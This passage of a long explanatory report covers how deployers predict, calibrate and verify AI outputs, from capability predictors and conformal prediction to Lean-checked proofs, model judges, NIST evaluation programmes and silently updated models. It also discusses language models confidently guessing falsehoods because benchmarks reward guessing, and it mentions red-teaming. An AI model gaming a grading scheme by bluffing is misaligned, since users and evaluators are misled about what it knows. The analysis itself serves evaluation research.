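| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama distinguished successes from failures as well as the demand ratings did, although it took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds for the random forest. The ratings had the advantage on unfamiliar tasks. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the predictor that used word embeddings did slightly worse than chance, probably because it had learned which topics a model did well on in the old benchmarks.

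Even predictions based on the demand ratings were less accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks, and the drop was largest for reasoning models. For GPT-4o the AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on unfamiliar benchmarks, but for OpenAI's o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in the data. They say that many of the benchmarks make quite different demands, so the other 19 may contain few questions like those in the one left out, and that there were too few very hard questions to find the limits of the strongest models. They expect a broader set of questions to prevent the drop, which is plausible but untested. The problem matters because most of today's leading models are reasoning models.

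Summaries of the study can overstate how well the method works. Microsoft's web page about the study, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will perform on new tasks. The preprint's closest figures are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on new questions from familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on unfamiliar tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 means that the predictor ranks a success above a failure 88% of the time, not that 88% of its predictions are right.

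The ADeLe Team acknowledges that it built this version before much stronger models and agents were released. It also criticises Epoch AI's capability index and METR's time horizon for reducing ability to a single dimension, and says that Epoch's index can shift whenever the set of models or benchmarks changes. An ADeLe profile depends only on the model's own answers. But a profile describes one version of a model, so the deployer has to run the questions again when the supplier changes the model. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same demand scales to choose small sets of test questions, which would reduce the work of retesting. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on the ADeLe questions in work on propensities, or how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do.

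A programming agent's performance depends on its harness as well as its model. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) adapts item response theory to estimate a task's difficulty from features of the task, and an agent's ability from features of its model and harness. The method can then predict results for a task that no agent has tried, or for a new pairing of model and harness, and the paper reports meaningful predictions in both cases. Such predictions are closer to what a deployer needs than a ranking of models, because companies often combine a well-known model with their own harness.

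### How far to trust a model's own confidence

Asking the model takes less work than training a predictor. Researchers can ask before it starts, by describing the task and asking how good it is at such work, or afterwards, by asking how sure it is of a particular answer. *PIE* (2025) points out that predicting success in advance is harder, since there is no answer yet to examine. But advance predictions make it possible to skip attempts that are likely to fail.

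*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) studied tasks where a model estimates a probability about a person or case without first seeing any examples. The models' ratings of their own skill at a task were comparatively poor predictors of how well they did, while their confidence in individual cases was more useful. Their probabilities were badly calibrated overall, but in many tasks the models were more accurate when they gave extreme probabilities than when they gave middling ones. A deployer could therefore accept the extreme answers and review the rest, although an answer of "95%" would not mean that the model was right 95% of the time.

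In agents, by contrast, Rabanser and colleagues saw more improvement in calibration than in discrimination.

### Does grading teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models state falsehoods confidently because the usual tests reward guessing. (Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.) The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

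Part of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text. They prove that a model generates false statements at least roughly twice as often as it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid, provided that plausible errors far outnumber valid statements and the model is well calibrated. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

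Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But if a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric, but an "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer with invented details.

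They propose to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering is worthwhile only above the stated confidence. The penalty is 1 point for *t* = 0.5, 3 points for *t* = 0.75 and 9 points for *t* = 0.9. (The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which does not match its own formula.)

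Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 of them right. Under ordinary grading, the second model scores higher, 76 to 70. With *t* = 0.5, it loses one point for each of its 24 wrong answers and scores 52, while the first still scores 70.

Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, because a separate test of hallucination has little influence if the main ones all reward guessing. Stating the target openly also makes the test fairer, since how cautious a model should be depends on the penalty. Testers could run the same questions at several values of *t* and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

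The mathematics is hard to dispute, but it shows only which behaviour scores best, not how much of real models' overconfidence comes from benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about grading and lists other causes, including training from human feedback that rewards confident answers whether or not they are right. If that training causes much of the overconfidence, new scoring rules for benchmarks won't be enough to fix it.

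Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already tried changing the training itself. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good answers, and the reward is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They report that such rewards can damage calibration and lead to more wrong answers in other subjects. In their method the model also states a confidence *c*, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier score. If one simply subtracts the Brier score, the reward is

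$$y-(c-y)^2$$

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when *c* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The model therefore earns the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues report that their method improved both accuracy and calibration. This is evidence that rewards affect calibration, and it means developers can improve calibration without waiting for the leaderboards to change. The model also doesn't have to abstain, since each deployer can decide how much confidence to require.

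A penalty for wrong answers does little to help a model whose confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The flat model, for example, should answer every question when *t* is 0.75 and none when *t* is 0.9. Kalai and colleagues also note that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories for a long answer with one small mistake, and that a question can be ambiguous in ways the grading doesn't account for. They add that letting the model search the web may reduce errors, but under ordinary grading, guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

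### Abstaining, and handing over to a person

A deployer can set a confidence threshold below which the system abstains and passes the case to a person. The right threshold depends on the costs of checks and errors. Suppose a clerk's check costs 2 euros, an undetected error costs 30 euros, and the clerk catches every error in the invoices they check. A check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 2/30, or about 7%, so the deployer should have the clerk check every invoice for which the system's confidence is below 93%.

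With the informative model from the table, the clerk checks the 20 invoices marked 20%, which costs 40 euros. Four errors among the rest cost 120 euros, so the total is 160 euros per hundred invoices. With the flat model, the clerk checks every invoice, which costs 200 euros. With the overconfident model, no invoice falls below 93%, so the firm checks nothing and loses 600 euros. A 97% cut-off, which the firm could have found by testing the model on 100 of its own invoices, would have reduced that total to 40 euros. A deployer can correct bad calibration with a modest amount of its own data, but bad discrimination is harder to fix because no choice of cut-off helps.

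The calculation also assumes that the clerk makes no mistakes. A clerk who overlooks a quarter of the errors would catch only 12 of the informative model's 16, and people who are used to a good system may overlook more.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right answer. Suppose the invoice reader assigns a probability to each amount printed on the page, and the firm wants a 90% guarantee.

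1. The firm draws 99 invoices at random and has a clerk find the correct amounts.
2. For each invoice, it records the probability that the model gave to the correct amount.
3. It sorts the 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as the cut-off, say 0.15. (In general, with *n* invoices and a permitted error rate α, it takes the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.)
4. For each new invoice, it keeps every amount with a probability of at least 0.15.

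The set will contain the correct amount at least 90% of the time. If it contains only one amount, the firm might pay that amount, and otherwise send the invoice to a clerk. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. A poor model produces larger sets, so more invoices go to the clerk.

The guarantee is an average over all invoices and over the random choice of the 99. If nine invoices in ten are printed and one is handwritten, the sets could contain the right amount for 95% of the printed invoices and only 45% of the handwritten ones, and still reach 90% overall. Sets with a single amount may also be right less than 90% of the time, so a firm that pays these invoices automatically needs to measure the error rate for them separately.

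The method assumes that the new invoice is exchangeable with the 99, which means someone who saw all 100 in a random order couldn't tell which one was new. Drawing all 100 at random from the same stream satisfies this assumption. If a new supplier sends invoices in an unfamiliar layout, the assumption fails and the guarantee may no longer hold. The method is also harder to apply to free text, where nobody can list all the possible answers.

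### Narrowing the permitted uses

A deployer can also make failures more predictable by permitting only the kinds of task that the model does well. This works if the model performs similarly on all tasks of the same kind, which may require defining the kinds narrowly. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, accuracy varied widely even between tasks that used the same dataset. A model could predict some facts about people well but fail to predict another fact about the same people. The paper concludes that a deployer must validate each task separately rather than rely on good results in the same subject area.

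Separate validation needs test cases for every task, and some will have very few. Kawano and colleagues address this with a statistical method that moves each task's estimate towards what the other tasks would predict, and moves it further when there are fewer cases. The weight on the task's own data is

$$\gamma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d}$$

where *d* is the variance of the task's own estimate and σ² is how much true success rates vary between tasks. Suppose the model reads 7 of 10 credit notes correctly, against 90% for documents in general. Then *d* is 0.7 × 0.3/10 = 0.021. If true rates typically differ by about 7 points (σ² = 0.005), γ is 0.19 and the estimate for credit notes is 86%.

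In tests on a benchmark and on people's ratings of real agent conversations, the method gave more accurate estimates than using each task's data alone, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But the firm in the example should check more credit notes before relying on the 86% to decide which uses to permit. If the model has particular difficulty with credit notes, its results on other documents are a poor guide to its accuracy on them, and moving the estimate towards the average hides the problem.

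### When the tasks change

All of these methods learn from past cases, so they can fail when the cases change. The deployer needs fresh data to notice this, but the easiest data to get are often misleading. Customers' complaints, for example, overrepresent bad answers. Kawano and colleagues measured the effect with PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users had rated every response. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, then estimated average satisfaction as if the samples were random. Larger samples narrowed the confidence intervals but didn't reduce the bias, so the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time.

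A small random sample is better. Each month, a clerk could check 100 randomly chosen invoices that the system accepted without review. If the system has been right on 95% of such invoices, a month with 92 correct is no cause for alarm, because chance alone would produce a result that low about one month in eight. A month with 85 correct would happen by chance less than once in a thousand months, so the firm should stop automatic payments until it finds out what changed.

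## Verification by proof, by test and by outside evaluators

Verification can apply to a single output, to the behaviour of the whole model, or to a claim about the model, and evidence on one of these is often weak evidence on the others. A clerk who compares an invoice with the amount the model read from it verifies a single output. Showing that the model reads every possible invoice correctly would require verifying the behaviour of the whole model. If the supplier advertises 99% accuracy, an outside evaluator can test that claim.

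On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Anyone with the right knowledge or software can check the proofs without access to the model, but even if every proof is correct, the model's next one could be wrong. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI says that it gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. Outsiders can't check those statements while the model and its failed attempts stay private.

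### What a proof checker checks

Proofs can be too long for human referees to verify fully. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the most efficient way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of reasoning and extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees could not certify the whole proof, and Hales looked for a way to check it by computer.

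Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. For example, the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even can be stated formally as follows: if *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for some integers *m* and *n*, then *a* + *b* = 2*k* for some integer *k*. The proof supplies *k* = *m* + *n* and the rules of arithmetic that turn 2*m* + 2*n* into 2(*m* + *n*). A small part of Lean called the kernel checks each step. An author can temporarily fill a gap with the keyword "sorry", but a finished proof must contain no "sorry" and no extra axioms.

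The kernel could have a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Having several versions matters for proofs that nobody can read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

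Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof, because no even prime is greater than 2. A long theorem can have the same fault if its conditions contradict one another, and Lean will still accept it. Someone therefore has to compare the statement, and every definition it relies on, with the intended theorem.

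Checking the formal statement can be much less work than reading the proof. One of OpenAI's October results excludes zeros of the Riemann zeta function from part of the region where they could lie. The written proof is 199 pages long. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which leaves little room for a misleading definition.

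Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow work for experts, but AI has made it much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a group of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, producing about 13 million lines of code, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, took 88 hours to find and another 17 to formalise and verify. Faster work is not always good work, however, and Quanta Magazine also mentions a May paper from Meta that claimed to formalise 26 textbooks and was full of errors.

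### What reviewers found in the 722 manuscripts

The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the repository's figure that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. Quanta Magazine puts the share with formal proofs at about a third.

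Some of the Lean code also proves less than the manuscript it accompanies. The Xena Project, a blog on formal mathematics, counted 290 theorems with Lean code in November and found that for around 38 of them, or 13%, the code did not state the manuscript's main theorem. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the example of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The manuscript claims to prove the whole conjecture, but the main theorem in the code is one of the manuscript's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a manuscript "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

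OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. OpenAI says its own audit found the faults, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, reports that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) were known to be faulty, but that figure depends on how much anyone had read by then. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal verification. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors,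 possibly serious ones. Some manuscripts are also so badly written that specialists give up. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

Errors can also spread, since the manuscripts build on each other. One proof addresses Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If those two results and the proof's own argument each had an independent 95% chance of being right, the proof as a whole would have about an 86% chance of being right.

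Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve as well as those it solved. The failures would not help anyone check a proof, but without them readers cannot tell how often to expect a useful result from the model. By OpenAI's figures, the model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%.

### When the code and the paper differ

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that valid Lean code can accompany a wrong written proof. They took the polynomial

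$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

which is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factorises it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. At *x* = 0 that product is −1, whereas *p*(0) is 1. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. It returned a correct proof based on the right factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true and the code proves it, but the written argument is still wrong.

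They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One step in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order *m* by using derivatives of another function up to order *m* + 4. The corresponding Lean theorem uses derivatives up to order *m* + 5, so it proves a weaker bound by a slightly different argument. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

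Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not say that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That would be enough for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but not for mathematicians who want to reuse a step from the paper, because Lean may never have checked that step.

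They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is in general harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), because it requires resolving the prose's ambiguities. No algorithm can solve the halting problem for all programs, yet programmers often prove that particular programs stop. Similarly, this theoretical result rules out a universal translator, but an expert can still compare one theorem with its nine lines of code.

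Some mathematicians want more than a certificate. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it himself. Relying on a well-tested checker is less of a problem for a company that only wants correct software.

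### Software tests and source checks

Most outputs have no formal proof of correctness, so code is usually tested instead. Suppose a model writes a function that splits a bill into equal instalments. The function passes tests that split 90 euros into three parts and 100 euros into four. But when it splits 100 euros into three, it returns 33.33 three times, which leaves the total one cent short. No test revealed the error because none used an amount that doesn't divide evenly.

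A programmer can instead write down a property, such as "the instalments add up to the bill", and have software test it on thousands of random amounts. This would find the missing cent almost immediately. Rare errors are harder to find, and 500 random tests have a 95% chance of missing a bug that affects one input in 10,000. A proof would cover every amount, but only for the property that someone wrote down. A function whose instalments always add up to the bill could still set the wrong due dates.

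Tests take seconds to run, so most of the work is deciding what the right results are. Having the same model write both the code and the tests saves people that work, but if the model treats a lost cent as acceptable when writing the code, its tests will probably accept the loss too.

For factual text, a checker can follow the citations. Software can confirm that a cited document exists and contains the quoted words, but a person or another model has to judge whether the passage supports the sentence. A report that profits rose 5% "before exceptional costs" does not support the sentence "profits rose 5%". The source may also be out of date, like the superseded procedure in Pan and colleagues' maintenance assistant example.

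Checking the citations in a paper does not reveal which ones are missing. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten sets of results, each with a Lean proof. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean had checked whether the theorems were true, but only people who knew the literature could see where the ideas came from.

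### A second model as judge

Asking another model to check an answer is much cheaper than asking an expert, and it works for text that no program can score. The checking model also makes mistakes, so a deployer has to measure how often it flags wrong answers and how often it mistakenly flags correct ones, using cases that people have already checked.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 invoices and gets 50 wrong, and a judge flags 80% of the wrong readings and 10% of the right ones.

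| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong readings | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Right readings | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A clerk who checks the 135 flagged invoices can correct 40 errors. Among the invoices that the judge accepts, the error rate is 1.2% instead of 5%. The judge is therefore useful even though 70% of its flags are false alarms.

The same judge is much worse at estimating the model's overall error rate. It flags 13.5% of the readings, although only 5% are wrong. If *a* is the share of wrong answers that it flags, *b* the share of right answers that it flags, and *f* the share that it flags overall, the corrected estimate is

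$$\text{error rate} = \frac{f-b}{a-b} = \frac{0.135-0.10}{0.80-0.10} = 0.05$$

This correction is sensitive to errors in *b*. If the deployer estimated *b* at 12% instead of 10%, the corrected error rate would be 2.2%, while an estimate of 8% would give 7.6%. An estimate based on only 100 hand-checked right answers can easily be off by that much. The two rates also depend on the task, so a judge that does well on invoices may do badly on contracts. Judges that compare two answers can favour the longer one or the one shown first, and swapping the order exposes the second bias.

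These verdicts can be uncertain in research mathematics. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on ten research problems for a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems "is hard to establish without expert review". The process included exchanges with ChatGPT for verification, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Experts found an error in one proof that OpenAI had been confident about. After expert feedback, OpenAI considered at least five of the proofs likely to be correct.

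A model can confidently object to a correct proof. The mathematician in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the October results, and it called at least one of the best-known of them "a serious hallucination". The article doesn't establish whether the model was right, so a reader would still need an expert to check.

Judges are more useful when they point to something a person can check. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare one step of the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. In under four minutes, it named the equation, the file and the lines where the number of derivatives differed. The researchers had told it they suspected a mistranslation. Such a leading question may also produce false alarms, but a person can quickly check the lines the model cites. A judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it checks, especially if both come from the same supplier.

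### Proofs about a whole neural network

Formal verification of a neural network aims to cover a whole range of inputs at once, whereas checking outputs one at a time guarantees nothing about inputs that nobody has tried. The engineer specifies the range and a property that the output should have. The software then proves that the property holds for every input in the range, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

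Suppose a tiny network approves a payment if its score *s* is above zero. It has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and two units that replace negative values with zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x-y), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\,x+y-1), \quad s = 2h_1 - h_2$$

At *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.5, *s* is 0.5 and the network approves. The engineer wants to know whether it would still approve if either input changed by up to 0.1. A quick method calculates a range for each unit separately. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so *s* is at least 2 × 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1, which is too low to prove that the network always approves. But $h_1$ cannot be 0.3 when $h_2$ is 0.7. Both units stay positive throughout the range, so *s* = *x* − 3*y* + 1, and its smallest value is 0.9 − 1.8 + 1 = 0.1. An exact method therefore proves that the network approves every input in this range.

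Exact methods need much more computation as networks grow, because each unit can be either zero or positive, so *n* units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) ruled out most combinations early and proved properties of collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 such units. One property was that a network would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Later tools can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters. They usually prove that tiny changes to a given picture's pixels won't change its label.

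Large language models are hard to verify by proof partly because they have billions of parameters or more. It is also hard to define mathematically which changes to a text should not affect the answer. A tiny change to a pixel should never change how a model labels a picture, but adding the word "not" to a request should often reverse the answer.

"Be helpful and accurate" is even harder to specify. A full specification of accuracy would need the right answer to every question a user might ask, including questions about future events. Helpfulness depends on what the person is trying to do. A patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together may want a yes or no, while a pharmacist may want the dose at which the danger begins. Engineers can specify parts of the task, such as "never recommend more than the maximum dose in this table", but a model that follows this rule could still recommend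 an unsafe dose if the table is wrong.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing is not enough for powerful systems, because no set of tests can cover every situation. They propose combining a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. It would be enough for the proof to show that, according to the world model, the probability of harm stays below a stated limit.

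The AI might propose a plan and a proof that the plan meets the specification, and a small trusted checker would reject any plan without a valid proof. The proof does not have to cover every parameter of a language model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help write the world models and the proofs. They compare their approach with the standards for aircraft and other safety-critical equipment, where the manufacturer has to show that the product is safe before anyone uses it.

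Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof applies to a symbolic model of the physical world rather than to the world itself. A proof about a model of a hospital therefore holds for the real hospital only as far as the model is accurate. For the dangers that people worry about most, such as whether a new molecule would harm people, an adequate model would require knowledge of human biology that nobody has and measurements too detailed to collect. Dickson also doubts that AI will solve these problems before dangerous systems arrive. Even a valid proof about a design doesn't establish that a particular machine follows that design, so someone has to inspect the machine repeatedly.

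Since then AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Besides Fermat's Last Theorem, Quanta Magazine lists the classification of finite simple groups, which the start-up Axiom Math formalised in November 2026. The original proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and Axiom says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. This progress supports Dalrymple and colleagues' expectation that AI would write difficult proofs, but it does little to answer Dickson's main objection, because proving a theorem about finite groups requires no measurements of the world.

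The two positions conflict least over software with narrow duties. The firm with the invoices could have a short program check each payment the model requests and release it to the bank only if the supplier is on an approved list and the amount matches an order. Engineers could prove, without understanding the model, that none of its outputs can bypass these rules. But if an employee had entered the wrong amount in the order, the program would still release a payment for that amount. Dickson's objection is much stronger for a claim such as "this assistant will never harm a patient", for which today's evidence has to come mainly from tests and experience.

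### What outside evaluators can check

A developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result, so buyers often want someone else to repeat the test. What an outside evaluator can find out depends on its access to the model.

| Access | What the evaluator can check | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public product or API | Answers to the evaluator's own tasks | What the model can do without its safety filters |
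| An API without those filters | Abilities that the filters normally block | How the model was trained, and whether it saw the test |
| The model's weights | A fixed copy, including its internal calculations | The training data and earlier failed versions |
| The developer's records | Contamination, discarded runs and selective reporting | Anything that the developer did not record |

Saying that a model cannot do something is a different claim from saying that the product refuses to do it. An evaluator with only the public product can test its refusals, but a clever user may get around them. Wider access requires more work from the developer, which has to protect trade secrets and stop the weights from leaking.

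Access can also be deep but limited to very few people. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, rests on sound mathematics. Hindustan Times reports that the company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. Until then, mathematicians outside the committee cannot check it for mistakes.

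Ordinary benchmark scores are rarely repeated independently. In the results that Reuel and colleagues collected, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Repeating a score means paying for every run and often guessing at settings the developer left out. A matching score would confirm that the developer reported its result honestly, but not that the benchmark is good.

### NIST's three programmes

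NIST has begun three projects that go beyond repeating published scores. One is the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a July 2026 programme that tests models on private (sequestered) data. PYMNTS reports that it begins with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Researchers can contribute datasets and learn how leading models perform on them. Developers can volunteer a model and get detailed results and a comparison with competitors.

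NIST plans four phases, and the first accepts only a limited number of outside models and tasks. NIST warns readers not to treat early results as predictions for every use, and says that publishing a result is not an endorsement. A developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part.

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) includes human testers in its evaluations. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a pilot that evaluates large language models at three levels. Model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised. In red-teaming, people try to make it misbehave, and in field testing, they use it in realistic scenarios. Experts annotate the results, and ARIA combines their judgments with the testers' feedback in a tree of scores. A reader can look at the overall score or follow a branch down to the score for one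 kind of behaviour.

Field tests can reveal problems that a fixed list of questions would not, such as users misunderstanding a correct answer. But they require recruiting and paying testers, and the results depend on who those testers are. NIST does not offer ARIA as a certification, and the article gives no results from the pilot.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own assessment. An organisation starts from its goals and chooses "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to what it wants to measure. For the invoice reader, an event might be a month in which the model and a clerk both read every invoice. The tool might be a program that compares their answers, and a block might be the accuracy on credit notes.

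NIST took comments on the draft from 7 August to 6 October 2026 and asked, among other things, whether its definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation were right. The method's flexibility suits general-purpose models, but it also means two companies may run different assessments under the same name. A buyer would therefore need to see which events and blocks a supplier had chosen.

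### Making a system easier to check

A deployer can make all these checks easier by designing the system for them, for example by asking for structured output, which means separate fields instead of a paragraph. An invoice reader could return the supplier, the net amount, the tax, the total and the place on the page where it found each figure. A program can then check that the net amount and tax add up to the total. In the earlier example of the 1,200-euro invoice, this would catch the model that always returns the subtotal as the total, because the net amount of 1,000 and the tax of 200 do not add up to 1,000. It would miss a model that accurately read the wrong invoice. The format should also allow "not found", since a model that must fill in every field may invent a value.

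Citations work best when they are precise. A nurse can check a link to one line of a patient's record in seconds, but may never check a link to the whole record. The system can also hide any sentence without a link, although this tends to remove useful conclusions that draw on many lines.

Logs let an investigator reconstruct what happened. They should record the input, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, each tool use, the output, the model version and any human corrections. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs in the October manuscripts came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so outsiders could learn little about how the model had reached the rest. A hospital's full logs also contain sensitive data, which the hospital has to protect and eventually delete.

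These records are of little use if the system has changed since the test. OpenAI promised to publish corrections to its manuscripts as new versions and to keep the old ones public, so a reviewer can say exactly which text contained an error. A deployer can likewise keep old versions of its prompts and tools, and can ask the supplier for a version of the model that won't change. Staying on an old version means missing improvements and security fixes.

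## Reliance on outside suppliers, as seen in deployed services

Most products built on a general-purpose model depend on several outside organisations, and each of them can change or withdraw its part.

### One invoice reader and its suppliers

Suppose the firm's invoice reader uses a software package to extract the text from each scan. The firm's program looks up the sender in a purchased database of companies, then sends the text to a model that a cloud host runs on its own machines. If the result passes the firm's checks, a banking tool prepares the payment. Before buying, the firm also read the results of an outside evaluator's test of the model.

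| Dependency | What it does for the invoice reader | How it could fail (invented examples) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Trains and updates the model | A new version reads "1.200" as 1.2 |
| Cloud host | Runs the model | It serves a cheaper copy, or goes offline |
| Software packages | Extract text and connect the programs | An update drops the minus sign from credit notes |
| Retrieval data | Supply company names and account numbers | A supplier's old bank account stays in the database |
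| Tools | Prepare the payment | The bank renames a field, so every request fails |
| Evaluators | Test the model before the purchase | They tested a different version |

Only the failed bank request and the offline host would produce an error message. In the other cases the invoice reader would keep running and return plausible amounts.

### A new model under the old name

Over nineteen months, DeepSeek customers who requested the model "deepseek-chat" received ten successive releases under that name. DeepSeek listed the releases in its public notes, but a customer's program would have kept running without any sign of the change. The name "deepseek-chat" is an alias, which the supplier can point at a newer model, whereas a snapshot is one fixed version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07.

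In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents and interfaces of nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered some kind of dated or numbered version. Five documented a snapshot that customers could pin, and only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

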